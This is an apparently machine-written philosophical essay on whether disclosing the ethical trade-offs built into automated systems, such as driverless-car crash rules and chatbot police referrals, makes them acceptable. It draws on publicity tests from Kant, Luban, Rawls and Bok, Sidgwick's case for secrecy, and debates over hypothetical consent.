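# Would People Accept a System's Ethical Trade-off If Told Beforehand? Disclosure, Users and the Public

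## What a built-in trade-off is and who is asked to accept it

A built-in trade-off is a rule or weighting, fixed before an automated system goes into use, that sacrifices some of one moral good (such as safety, privacy or fairness) for another, or favours one group of people over another. Engineers, companies and regulators set these rules, and most of the people affected have no part in setting them. One way to judge a trade-off is to ask whether those people would accept it if someone explained it to them beforehand. Philosophers asked this kind of question about laws and governments long before anyone asked it about software. More recently, psychologists have begun to ask samples of the public such questions.

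Suppose a driverless car comes up behind two pedestrians walking along the edge of a narrow road. Passing close to them keeps its passenger as safe as possible but puts the pedestrians at greater risk, and moving out towards the oncoming lane shifts some of that risk to the passenger. The risks are small either way, but the car has to take some path past them. A crash rule is a rule for distributing harm or risk among people when a driverless car cannot avoid all of it.

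Suppose a ChatGPT user types something that reads like a plan to hurt a stranger. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag the conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), said the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

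The car divides a single good, bodily safety, among several people. The chatbot company weighs one person's privacy against another's safety, and the two have no common unit of measurement.

### From a weight to a path

Software that steers a car usually generates many candidate paths, works out a cost for each and drives the cheapest. The formula that produces the cost is a cost function. Stripped down to the moral conflict above, it needs only two terms:

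cost = (weight on passenger risk × passenger risk) + (weight on outsider risk × outsider risk)

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. Suppose the car can pass the pedestrians in three ways, with the following invented risks in some small unit.

| Path | Passenger risk | Outsider risk | Cost, weights 1 and 1 | Cost, weights 3 and 1 | Cost, weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
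| Pass close | 1 | 6 | 7 | **9** | 31 |
| Move out a little | 3 | 2 | **5** | 11 | 13 |
| Move out a lot | 7 | 1 | 8 | 22 | **12** |

If the designers weight everyone's risk equally, the car moves out a little, and this path also has the lowest total risk. If they count the passenger's risk three times, the car passes close to the pedestrians, and if they count the pedestrians' risk five times, it moves out a lot. The road, the sensors and the predictions are the same in all three cases.

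The table also shows that different weights can produce the same behaviour. The car passes close only when the passenger's weight is more than double the outsiders', and moves out a lot only when the outsiders' weight is more than four times the passenger's. Every setting in between gives the same middle path. So a passenger who knows the weights but not the risks they multiply cannot tell what the car will do.

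No measurement supplies the right weights. The philosopher Patrick Lin made this point early. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), he argues that people must stipulate such values and ideally agree on them, and that any decision to hit one object rather than another contains a judgement about their relative weight.

A published planner shows what a fuller version looks like. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that samples many paths, estimates the risk each one puts on every road user, and sets aside any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless nothing better is available. It then takes the cheapest of what remains, and repeats the whole procedure at the next time step. The part of the cost that concerns risk is

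J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk over everyone in the scene, J_E measures how unequally the risk falls, and J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight given to people who brought the danger on themselves, for instance by breaking traffic rules. These terms can conflict. A path with risks of 0 and 4 has a lower average than one with risks of 3 and 2, but a much less equal spread, so the choice between them depends on how the terms are weighted. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) replied to the planner in the journal that had published it. One complaint in the debate that followed was that some of the planner's principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

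Geisslinger and colleagues compared the planner with equal weights to a "selfish" version that counted only the risk to the car, running both through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the hundred highest risks for each group, the risk to the car was about the same under both versions, but the risks to other road users, above all cyclists and pedestrians, were clearly lower with equal weights. In the simulated crashes, total harm to other road users was similar under both versions, though there were few crashes to count. The team did not recommend any particular weights and wrote that these should come from "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users".

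A more recent planner, described in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the two-term formula. It averages one cost for the risk the car estimates for itself and another for the risk as seen from each other road user's position, including how predictable the car's next move is to them. In 683 simulated scenarios, the averaged version raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with a purely egoistic version, and cut that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A purely altruistic version had the worst overall risk because it shifted so much onto the car. The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, so the percentages describe the planner more than they predict real traffic.

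Sometimes the law fixes part of the weighting. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024), a 2022 European Commission regulation on automated driving covers situations with an unavoidable risk to human life. In these, the software may not rank lives by age, gender or other personal traits, or put life outside the vehicle below life inside it. This appears to rule out the table's weights of 3 and 1. It is less clear whether the regulation permits 1 and 5, since a ban on ranking people outside the vehicle lower leaves open whether a maker may rank them higher.

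The stakes in a built-in trade-off can be lower than life and death. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) uses the example of a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, a situation far more common than an unavoidable crash. Staying behind delays the passenger, while overtaking may reduce the cyclist's safety margin.

The weight the chatbot company gives each harm sets its threshold for reporting a conversation to the police. Suppose it counts a needless report as a harm of 1 and an attack that a report would have prevented as a harm of 50. Reporting then does less expected harm whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If the attack counts as 10, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI publishes no such number and describes its criteria for referral as flexible, but whoever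 judges one conversation "credible" and another not is still applying a threshold.

### Why such choices can be disclosed at all

A human driver who suddenly meets the pedestrians has a second or two to react. If the driver swerves the wrong way, most people see it as a reflex and an accident. Lin argues that programmers cannot use reflexes as an excuse, because they write the code without that time pressure, perhaps a year or more before the crash. Lin thinks a programmer who knowingly wrote a cost function that led to a death might look like a premeditated killer, and one who never noticed the possibility might look grossly negligent.

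That comparison is harsh on the programmer, who has to set a weight for a whole fleet and for thousands of situations, most of which no one can picture in detail. Leaving risk out of the formula does not remove the trade-off either. Geisslinger and colleagues also tested a standard planner that ignored risk, and it exposed every group to more of it. Still, the programmer does decide in advance, which means that a written rule governing many cases, unlike a reflex, can be explained to people before it affects any of them. Advance disclosure means telling people about a trade-off before the system acts on them.

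Lin's example shows why this might matter morally. A car on a cliff road meets a school bus partly in its lane, and the software drives the car over the edge to spare the 28 children and their driver. The passenger might have made the same choice, but Lin considers that very different from a machine making it without the passenger's "consent or foreknowledge that self-sacrifice was even a possibility".

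Disclosure gets harder when the system learns its behaviour. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) puts average risk, equality and worst-case harm into the cost function of a driving system that learns by trial and error. The designers can still publish the weight given to each factor, but the weights describe what training rewarded, and the finished system may follow them only roughly.

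### Taking the question apart

Nearly every word of the question "Would people accept it if told beforehand?" is open to interpretation, including "told." A carmaker could tell people a principle (every life counts equally), a rule (no one outside the car ranks below anyone inside), the weights themselves, or the outcomes it expects, such as a certain number fewer injuries to pedestrians and a certain number more to passengers. Someone might readily accept the principle but object to the outcomes. The outcomes also depend on more than the rule. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that sensors have more trouble with small bodies, so children may be harder to detect, and that a fall in the total number of crashes can hide a shift of risk from people in cars to people on foot. A carmaker could therefore describe its code truthfully and still give people a false idea of who will get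 hurt.

When people learn of a rule, and from whom, may matter as much. A buyer can hear about a crash rule from the manufacturer before paying, from a regulator, or from a newspaper after the first death. OpenAI's August 2025 statement on police referrals appeared partway through a long post about mental health. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, called it "buried" and reported that people were incensed. OpenAI has since published a separate post on the subject. On its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) page, the company also tells users that it monitors activity with automated tools and human reviewers. A policy from OpenAI (2026) on when it hands over user data is, by its own terms, meant only for police and other government officials. Anyone may be able to read it, but it is not written to inform the users whose data it concerns.

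A user is a person who buys, rides in or talks to the system. A bystander is a person who has not chosen to use the system but whom it can harm or protect, such as a pedestrian at the roadside or a stranger named in a chat. The public is everyone entitled to a say on what the system may do, including users and bystanders. A company could explain its rule to users at purchase or sign-up, but it has no such opportunity with bystanders. Lin urged carmakers to explain themselves to society at large as well as to customers, since robot cars can also harm people who never ride in them.

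These labels make it easy to confuse two different comparisons. A researcher can ask one person to answer in two roles, first as a citizen who thinks about everybody's safety and then as a buyer who thinks about the family car, or can ask two groups of different people, such as car owners and people who cannot drive. If the answers differ in the first design, the conflict lies within a single person, who stands to gain as a pedestrian some of what they lose as a passenger under a strict rule. In the second design, one group may permanently bear the burden while the other benefits, and neither can correct that imbalance by reflecting on it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) uses the first design. It discusses the rules people are willing to accept as citizens and to be subjected to as car owners, so its results describe conflict within individuals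 better than conflict between drivers and pedestrians.

Accepting a trade-off can mean at least four things: judging it moral, wanting the law to allow it, using a system that contains it, or not protesting. Bonnefon and colleagues asked separately whether a crash rule was moral, whether the law should enforce it and whether people would buy a car that followed it, and the answers differed. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether certain AI applications should be developed and whether they would use them. Not protesting is the weakest sign of acceptance, because people also don't protest against rules they have never heard of. A user who dislikes a rule can refuse to buy the product, while a bystander can only disapprove, vote or complain.

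Stated acceptance is what people say in a survey they would accept, buy or allow, and it may not match what they do. Lin gave that warning in a radio interview, WFAE's *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars* (2015), and added that people might not always know what they want. Informed acceptance is agreement by someone who understands the trade-off, its likely effects and the alternatives. A respondent who answers a survey question after reading two lines about a runaway car probably lacks that understanding.

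Acceptance in all these senses is a fact about people that researchers can try to measure. Acceptability is whether a trade-off deserves their agreement, whatever they say. Hölzer warns that data on how people judge cannot by themselves show whether those judgments are justified.

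## The publicity test: could the rule survive being announced?

Surveys can't settle whether a trade-off deserves acceptance, so philosophers have looked for tests that don't depend on counting answers. Under one of the oldest, a rule is probably unjust if someone can carry out a plan based on it only by keeping the rule secret. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of this test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states might end war for good.

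Kant's test covers "actions relating to the right of other human beings". He holds that such actions "are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, 2005). A maxim is the rule a person acts on, together with its purpose. A carmaker's maxim might be to put passengers well ahead of everyone else on the road because passengers pay for the car.

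Kant meant the publicity test for law and politics. He called it "only negative", meaning that a maxim that cannot be public is wrong, but one that can be public may still be wrong for some other reason. The test applies to the maxim, not to each act, so a detective can follow a suspect in secret under a publicly known rule without failing the test. The public Kant had in mind is also an ideal one. Kevin Davis, a scholar quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*, describes its members as rational people demanding only that others respect the right of humanity. An opinion poll would therefore not prove that a crash rule passes or fails Kant's test.

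Built-in trade-offs suit the test in one way, because designers write their weights down, whereas observers usually have to guess a politician's maxim. But a weight is only part of a maxim. Two companies could both give a passenger's risk triple weight, one because it believes carmakers owe a special duty to their passengers and the other because it wants to sell more cars. People who saw only the weight could not tell which reason a company had.

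### How public is public?

The legal philosopher David Luban, whose 1996 chapter on the principle shaped much of the later discussion, distinguished three grades of publicity. The first is general knowledge, where each person knows the rule or can find it out. The second is mutual knowledge, where each person also knows that the others know it. The third is critical debate, where people argue about what they know.

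A carmaker that posts its weights on a website makes them generally known at most. Mutual knowledge, where people also know that others know, can change how strangers treat each other. Suppose driverless cars always stop for anyone who steps into the road. Pedestrians who know this may start crossing wherever it is convenient, and passengers who know that pedestrians know it will expect slow journeys through town. The same rule can therefore have different effects depending on who knows about it.

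Critical debate is harder to define. If it only means that a rule is fit for discussion, it excludes almost nothing. If it means that people accept the rule after discussing it, the result depends on who takes part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant probably meant neither, because he expected the test to be easy enough for a person to do in their head.

### When announcing a rule defeats it

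Kant's general account suggests that a maxim fails when a rational public would reject it, but in his examples a maxim fails because announcing it would stop it from working.

Kant applies the test to rebellion when he asks whether a people may overthrow a tyrant. He imagines them announcing, before they set up a state, that they will use force against its head on certain occasions. Kant argues that a head of state whom the people may lawfully attack is not really the head, so they could never found the state on those terms. Since announcing the maxim defeats its purpose, he concludes that rebellion is wrong. But the ruler can openly threaten every rebel leader with death, because a ruler with "irresistible power" loses nothing by announcing it.

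In Kant's other main example, a large state wants to annex a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this maxim, small states would quickly unite against it, or rival powers would compete to take the small state. The plan would then fail, which for Kant shows that it is illegitimate.

Most readers will agree with Kant about annexation, but his reasoning depends on the neighbours being able to resist. If they are weak and no outside power cares, the large state can publish its plans and carry them out anyway. Kant saw this, and wrote that "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans". The test is only negative, so he can add that plans that pass it may still be unjust. Even so, a test that is easier for the powerful to pass is an odd guide to justice. A chatbot company whose users have no alternative could announce a harsh rule on its front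 page and lose almost none of them.

The opposite problem arises when police plan a surprise raid on a local mafia. Announcing the date would defeat the plan because the suspects would stay away, but that hardly makes the raid unjust.

| Maxim | Would announcing it defeat the purpose? | Would a fair-minded public approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex a small neighbour that has possible allies | Yes | No |
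| Annex a small neighbour that no one will defend | No | No |
| Raid the mafia next Tuesday | Yes | Yes |
| Fine drivers who block fire hydrants | No | Yes |

If self-defeat decides the matter, the raid fails and the annexation of a friendless neighbour passes. Both results are wrong.

The philosopher Peter Singer once asked Luban why self-defeat should count as a moral objection. Kant's own answer was that the principle, like an axiom, is certain but cannot be proved. Luban gave a more useful answer, that a maxim's defeat by being announced is a sign of injustice only when the reaction that defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Small states that unite to avoid conquest have such grounds, but gangsters who leave town to avoid arrest do not.

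This repair sorts the cases correctly, but the test is no longer the quick way to detect injustice that Kant wanted, because the person applying it must first decide whose resistance is justified. The test is still useful, since applying it to a secret rule means asking who would act differently if they knew about the rule and whether they would be right to do so.

### Rawls, and rules that people can check

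In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applies the publicity requirement at an earlier stage, when people choose the basic principles of their society. He imagines them choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in that society. They must assume that everyone will know the principles as well as if they had all agreed to them. The principles have to work when they are common knowledge, and this knowledge should itself help keep cooperation stable.

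*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013) shows how demanding Rawls's publicity condition is by comparing it with two weaker requirements. The weakest rules out a moral theory only if, in some circumstances, the theory would require everyone not to believe it. A stricter version rules out a theory if it would ever require even one person not to believe it. Rawls's condition is stricter still, since everyone must be able to accept the theory and openly acknowledge it to one another. If these requirements applied to software rules as well as to moral theories, a company's crash rule that works only while pedestrians don't know about it would fail the two stricter ones. It could pass the weakest, because the company's engineers know the rule.

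Rawls also wanted public rules to be clear enough for people to know what they require, and wanted people to be able to check whether others comply. Published weights do badly on the first requirement, since a passenger can't tell from them what the car will do at the next junction. Compliance is easier to check, because it can be judged from overall results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of littering: although no one can watch every walker, anyone can see whether the park is clean. Similarly, a regulator could compare injuries to people inside and outside the cars across a whole fleet, without reconstructing each decision.

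The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Rawls's condition was too demanding. In wartime Britain people felt obliged to do their bit, though nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice that required. Cohen also imagines a husband who says his back hurts too much to wash up. His wife may be unable to verify this, but that is no reason to give up the principle that couples should share housework fairly, since the principle requires only an honest effort.

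One reply to Cohen is that exactness matters more as the individual's sacrifice grows relative to the benefit. A person asked to make a large sacrifice has good reason to want to know how much is required and whether others are making it too. On that view, a carmaker that shifts a serious risk of death to its passengers owes them a more exact statement than a carmaker that makes its passengers wait behind a cyclist.

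Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied Rawls's idea to everyday government in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices without forbidding any of them. They argue that a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Officials who enrol workers in a pension by default, for example, should be happy to explain what they are doing and why. Thaler and Sunstein would reject subliminal messages even if the government announced the programme, because citizens could not notice the messages and so could not monitor their use. A general announcement may therefore not be enough if people cannot see the rule at work, a limit that Kant's test does not address. Experimenters have since tested the separate question of whether a nudge still works once people know about it.

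### Bok's test: ask some real people

Sissela Bok applied the idea to individual decisions in *Lying* (1978). As Fullinwider restates the argument in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Bok starts from a strong presumption against lying, because liars benefit from a general trust that they do nothing to maintain. The presumption can be overcome, but liars are bad judges of when, because they easily find good reasons for a lie where the person deceived almost never finds any. Bok therefore asks whether a reasonable public would accept the lie.

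In the first stage of the procedure, the would-be liar looks for truthful alternatives, weighs the arguments on both sides and imagines how other reasonable people would respond. In the second stage, where possible, the liar consults actual people to correct a biased imagination. These include colleagues and friends, but also "persons of all allegiances", whose outlook and experience are different.

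Fullinwider illustrates the bias with a recruiter from Bok's book. To get candid references, she invents unflattering rumours about job candidates and watches how their referees react. She is proud of the method, and it has apparently never occurred to her that somebody could use it on her. An invented rumour could leave her boss with doubts about her and keep her from being promoted. If she disliked having the method used on her, that would not settle whether it is wrong, since there may be other reasons on either side, but she hasn't begun to look for them.

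Fullinwider admits that most people tempted to lie have no time to assemble a panel, so they have to rely on imagination. Designers of automated systems usually do have time to consult cyclists, people who cannot drive and families who have lost someone in a crash. If they consult only their own engineers, they have done only the easier part of what Bok asks.

Bok goes further for governments, arguing that deceptive practices are justifiable in a democracy only if citizens can openly debate them and consent to them in advance. Her example is the unmarked police car. A legislature can debate whether police should use such cars, and signs can warn drivers that they do. Identifying the cars would make the practice pointless, so citizens consent to the method without knowing about each use.

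This also deals with the mafia raid. The police can't announce beforehand that they will raid particular premises next Tuesday, but they can announce the wider rule that they search premises without notice when a judge agrees that there is good evidence. They are acting on both rules, and the wider one justifies the narrower one.

### The argument for keeping a rule secret

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. Everyone discussed so far assumes instead that a rule is worse if it needs secrecy.

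1. The right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering.
2. An act's effects include what other people learn from it. They may copy it in the wrong circumstances or become less willing to trust each other.
3. How large these effects are depends on how many people find out.
4. So an act may be right if almost nobody finds out, and wrong if many people do.
5. If people generally believed step 4, they would hide their wrongdoing more readily. It is therefore better that most people do not believe it.

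Steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny, and step 4 follows from them if step 1 is accepted. Step 5, which concludes that the case for secrecy should itself be kept secret, has embarrassed utilitarians ever since.

Sidgwick compares celibacy and lying to show when an exception must be concealed. If everyone chose celibacy, the human race would end, yet society can openly let anyone be celibate because most people's wish to marry doesn't depend on thinking celibacy wrong. The aversion to lying, however, does depend on believing that lying is wrong, so it would fade if society openly allowed people to lie whenever they liked. A few people might do more good than harm by lying, but only while everyone else still believes that no one may lie.

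Sidgwick also knew that some exceptions need no concealment. Suppose a voter lies when someone asks how they voted in a secret ballot. If everyone did this, people would stop believing such answers, which would only make the ballot more secret. Society could therefore openly adopt a rule allowing voters to lie about how they voted.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors who decided what was good for the people they ruled. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended the view in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, in which whether an act is right depends on its results.

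In one of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's cases, a soldier with two small children deserts and begs for mercy. The fixed penalty is life imprisonment, and only a few trustworthy people know what happened. The general destroys the file and posts the man behind the lines. If word got out that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general could not defend the decision in public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the decision may still be right.

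A much harder case to accept is that of a surgeon who could kill one patient undetected and use the organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that if secrecy were perfect and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again, a consequentialist must call the killing right. They add that no one should recommend it even in private, since real doctors lack such certainty and patients who heard of it would stay away from hospitals. They think the revulsion most people feel is useful and does not show that consequentialism is false.

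Critics sometimes reply that morality is public by definition. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think this avoids the question, because someone deciding whether to do good in secret cannot learn what to do from a definition. The general also does not have to claim a special privilege, since he can accept that anyone in his position, with the same assurance of secrecy, should do what he does.

The philosopher Brad Hooker attacked Sidgwick's position in *Ideal Code, Real World*. He holds that an act is right if it accords with the code whose general acceptance would have the best results. On this view, deceiving the public for its own good is wrong even when it would do more good overall. Hooker imagined one genius among a million people who can understand only very simple rules, and said that even the genius should follow those rules except to prevent disaster.

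De Lazari-Radek and Singer criticized Hooker's exception. Suppose the simple rule is "hold your post until ordered to retreat", and the genius runs because he alone sees that further fighting is useless. A television crew asks him why he ran. An honest answer would encourage everyone else to use their own judgement, and the country's defence would collapse. The genius must lie to prevent that disaster, so Hooker's exception seems to permit secret morality after all.

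Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, replied that if consequences decide everything, as the rival theory holds, they also decide whom people should blame and punish. The right act could then be one that others ought to condemn and even punish, because condemning it would also have the best results. Hooker wants moral rules to be suitable for teaching to children, guiding behaviour and justifying it to others. A rule that nobody may state serves none of these purposes. His reply does not refute the disaster case, in which a secret exception may sometimes be needed, but it shows how much of ordinary morality would be lost if such exceptions determined what "right" means.

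Both sides usually favour openness. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give five reasons why consequentialists should, and one of them applies well to companies. Colonial administrators who discussed policy only among themselves easily persuaded themselves that whatever served the empire also served the people they governed, because nobody in those discussions could contradict them.

Sidgwick's argument also needs conditions that built-in trade-offs rarely meet. He points out that an army marching over a bridge may break it although a single traveller does no harm. The deserting father is like the single traveller, but a crash rule is more like the army because every car in the fleet follows it. The rule could also become public, since many engineers know it, documents leak, and a court may order the company to hand over its files after a death. Anyone who justifies a hidden rule by its good results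 also has to count the results of its discovery.

### A fraud detector that cannot publish its threshold

The case for secrecy is stronger for systems that face an opponent. In an invented example, a bank holds any transfer above £2,000 to a new recipient for a day while staff check it. Each month it holds 2,000 honest transfers and 80 fraudulent ones, so it delays 25 honest transfers for every fraud it stops. The rule trades honest customers' convenience for security.

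Now suppose the bank publishes the threshold to inform its customers. This makes the trade-off worse for them, because most thieves start sending £1,990 at a time. The bank then catches five frauds a month instead of 80, but still delays 2,000 honest customers, or 400 for each fraud stopped. Lowering the threshold to £500 would force thieves to make more and smaller transfers, but the bank might then hold 15,000 honest payments a month.

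By Luban's standard this secret is acceptable, because thieves have no justified claim to the information they would use. But secrecy also inconveniences honest customers. A couple sending the deposit for a house would like to know that the money may arrive a day late. Without revealing the number, the bank can warn everyone that large transfers to new recipients may take an extra day, and let customers arrange a check beforehand. It can also publish how many honest payments it holds for each fraud it stops, how long the checks take and how to complain.

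Suppose the software also raises the suspicion score of customers who live in certain poor districts. The bank would want to keep this secret too, and could again say that disclosure would help criminals, but its real fear is that customers would protest and regulators would intervene. They would have good grounds to do so, so this secret fails Luban's test even though it is part of the same system as the threshold.

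A vague enough announcement would hide the difference. "We use confidential criteria to prevent fraud" is true of both versions of the software, and few people would object to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one of the deepest problems with Kant's test, because the more general a maxim's wording, the more easily it passes, and Kant never specified how general a maxim should be. Even Sidgwick's doctrine might pass if its supporters announced only that any means serving the utilitarian ideal is appropriate.

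No formula determines how much detail to disclose, but the bank example suggests a working rule. The bank should keep adding detail until the next detail would mainly help people who have no justified use for it. Under this rule, it should disclose the districts, since residents need to know about them to object, but not the figure of £2,000. When a detail would help both thieves and honest customers, the bank has to weigh the benefit to customers against the help to thieves, preferably with someone outside the bank checking the result.

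### Neither confirming nor denying

Governments have faced a more acute version of the bank's problem. Under freedom of information laws, citizens can ask for official documents, and an authority that refuses normally has to give its reason, which can itself reveal the secret. If an intelligence agency replies that it cannot release its file on someone for security reasons, it has revealed that the file exists. American law lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship at issue in *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976).

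The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a reply need not fail the publicity test, even though it hides both the document and the reason for withholding it. A legislature can openly adopt a rule that lets an agency withhold its reason when giving it would reveal information the agency may lawfully protect. Citizens can debate which grounds are legitimate, and there can be procedures for checking that agencies stick to them. The person who asked for the document learns nothing about it but knows that the law allows this kind of answer and why.

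Sidgwick, by contrast, wanted to conceal the doctrine that permits concealment. Luban objects, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, that officials would be making secret decisions and also hiding "the very fact that they have awarded this permission to themselves". Courts and parliaments could not review this power because they would not know it existed.

The bank can therefore refuse to tell a customer why it stopped a payment, provided it has announced in advance that it sometimes withholds its reasons and has explained why. This is enough only if somebody independent can examine the actual threshold. Otherwise, the customer cannot tell whether the bank is protecting its fraud controls or hiding the list of districts, since it would send the same letter in either case.

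Disclosure rules can also discourage people from recording their decisions. Civil servants who know that citizens may request their documents sometimes discuss awkward matters aloud instead of writing them down. A design team that had to publish every weight might likewise avoid writing weights and leave the trade-off to whatever the system learned in training. A regulator would have to test such a system, as well as read about it, to know what it does.

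Chatbot companies can make part of the bank's argument. If OpenAI published the exact signs that lead it to report a conversation to the police, someone planning an attack could avoid them. But that doesn't justify hiding the practice itself, the kinds of threat it covers or the number of people OpenAI reports.

Carmakers have a weaker case for secrecy. Hardly anyone could exploit the knowledge that a car gives its passenger's risk three times the weight of a pedestrian's. A company may have a fair claim to protect its planner's code as a trade secret, but that ratio reveals very little about the engineering. If the company's real worry is that pedestrians would object, the ratio is the kind of secret that Kant's test, with Luban's repair, was meant to rule out.

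## Would have agreed and has agreed: two kinds of consent

A company could announce a rule without embarrassment but never ask anyone to agree to it. The rule's defenders may then say that people would have agreed if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning consent a person would have given under stated conditions but has not given.

Sometimes it seems to be enough that a person would have agreed. The philosopher David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to live. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for this, and she cannot give it. Most people think the doctor may go ahead, because the patient would surely have said yes. In another of Enoch's cases, someone is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A passer-by who does not share their language holds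 them back by force. The walker objects, but would have agreed if they had known about the danger.

The bridge example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which allows the passer-by to use force only if the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time for a warning. If crossing is merely risky, the passer-by should warn the walker and stand aside, since only the walker can judge whether the reason for crossing is worth the risk. Most built-in trade-offs are more like the risky bridge. A crash rule, for example, shifts small probabilities of harm from one person to another, and the carmaker has months to explain it.

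### Dworkin: "no contract at all"

The best-known attack on hypothetical consent is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973), which criticizes Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance. Dworkin granted that people behind the veil would choose Rawls's principles, but asked why this should bind anyone now. An actual contract is itself a reason to hold people to its terms, so someone who miscalculates and signs a bad deal usually has to keep it. A hypothetical contract gives no such reason, because "it is no contract at all".

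Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player can say, probably correctly, that the second would have agreed before the game to throw in the hand if this happened. Dworkin thinks this is only a vivid way of saying that the solution is fair and that only someone with winning cards would oppose it. If the second player could show that the solution was unfair, the hypothetical agreement would not count in its favor.

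Hypothetical consent is even weaker when people would have given it before learning something important. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should force a sale at $100 on Wednesday, since the owner was merely lucky that nobody made an offer on Monday. Likewise, a carmaker should not hold buyers to a rule that they would have accepted before the first injury figures came out.

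Dworkin adds that a player might have agreed to a rule only because they badly wanted to play. Similarly, many people who rely on a chatbot for their work would accept almost any condition to keep it. The company could be very confident that they would accept, but this would do very little to justify the condition.

Even Dworkin made an exception for the unconscious patient. If the patient later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and then condemns the doctor for giving one, the doctor can fairly answer that the patient would have consented at the time. The patient was already inclined towards the treatment, so he "has lost nothing by not being consulted". The objection is therefore strongest against claims about what people would have accepted at another time or with different knowledge, and weaker against a well-founded claim about what a particular person wanted when the decision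 was made.

### The transitivity argument

A second objection is that the prediction justifies nothing, even if it is right about the person and the time. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the transfusion, it runs as follows.

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living and her attachment to people and projects.
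3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

A carmaker might say that buyers would have accepted its crash rule because the rule prevents the most injuries. In that case, the company can defend the rule by the injuries it prevents, without mentioning buyers. Mentioning them may even do harm if it distracts a critic from asking for the injury figures.

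Both objections leave hypothetical consent a modest role as evidence. Enoch compares it to asking "What would Jesus do?" A Christian can find the question useful without thinking that Jesus's choice makes an act right. Similarly, if well-informed drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would all accept a crash rule, that is some evidence that the rule is fair, since they may notice burdens that the engineers missed. The evidence is weaker once the burdens are already known, and weaker still if the people whose answers the company predicts stand to gain from the rule. Whether a survey can reliably predict those answers is a separate question.

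Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can help justify treatment, not only serve as evidence, so he rejects the move from step 4 to step 5. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure. A biologist may still be right to explain an effect by the substance's solubility, because any other structure that made it soluble would have had the same effect. Likewise, the patient might have consented from fear of death, blind obedience to doctors or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whatever her reason would have been, then the fact that she would have consented helps justify the treatment. David Estlund makes a similar point more bluntly in *Normative Consent and Authority*, where he says that showing that a ground has a further ground beneath it does not show that it isn't a ground.

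This reply works best when the imagined change is small, such as "if she had been conscious" or "if he had known about the bridge". It works much less well for "if they had been rational", because asking what a rational person would accept is already close to asking which reasons are good. Estlund separates claims about a particular person's actual attitudes from claims about what anyone would accept by some standard of reason or morality. In one of Estlund's examples, a disease threatens a man's singing, and the only operation that would stop it would end his career as a saxophonist. A surgeon who cannot ask him has to consider what this man cares about. A company that says "any reasonable customer would accept our rule" has not considered what any particular customer cares about, and the transitivity argument applies fully to its claim.

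### Two patients who would refuse

To show that hypothetical consent matters in itself, Enoch imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments rule out a transfusion. Survival would be just as good for her as for the first patient, so if only the benefit counted, the two cases would be morally the same. Enoch is unsure whether the doctor may treat her, but is sure that the cases differ morally.

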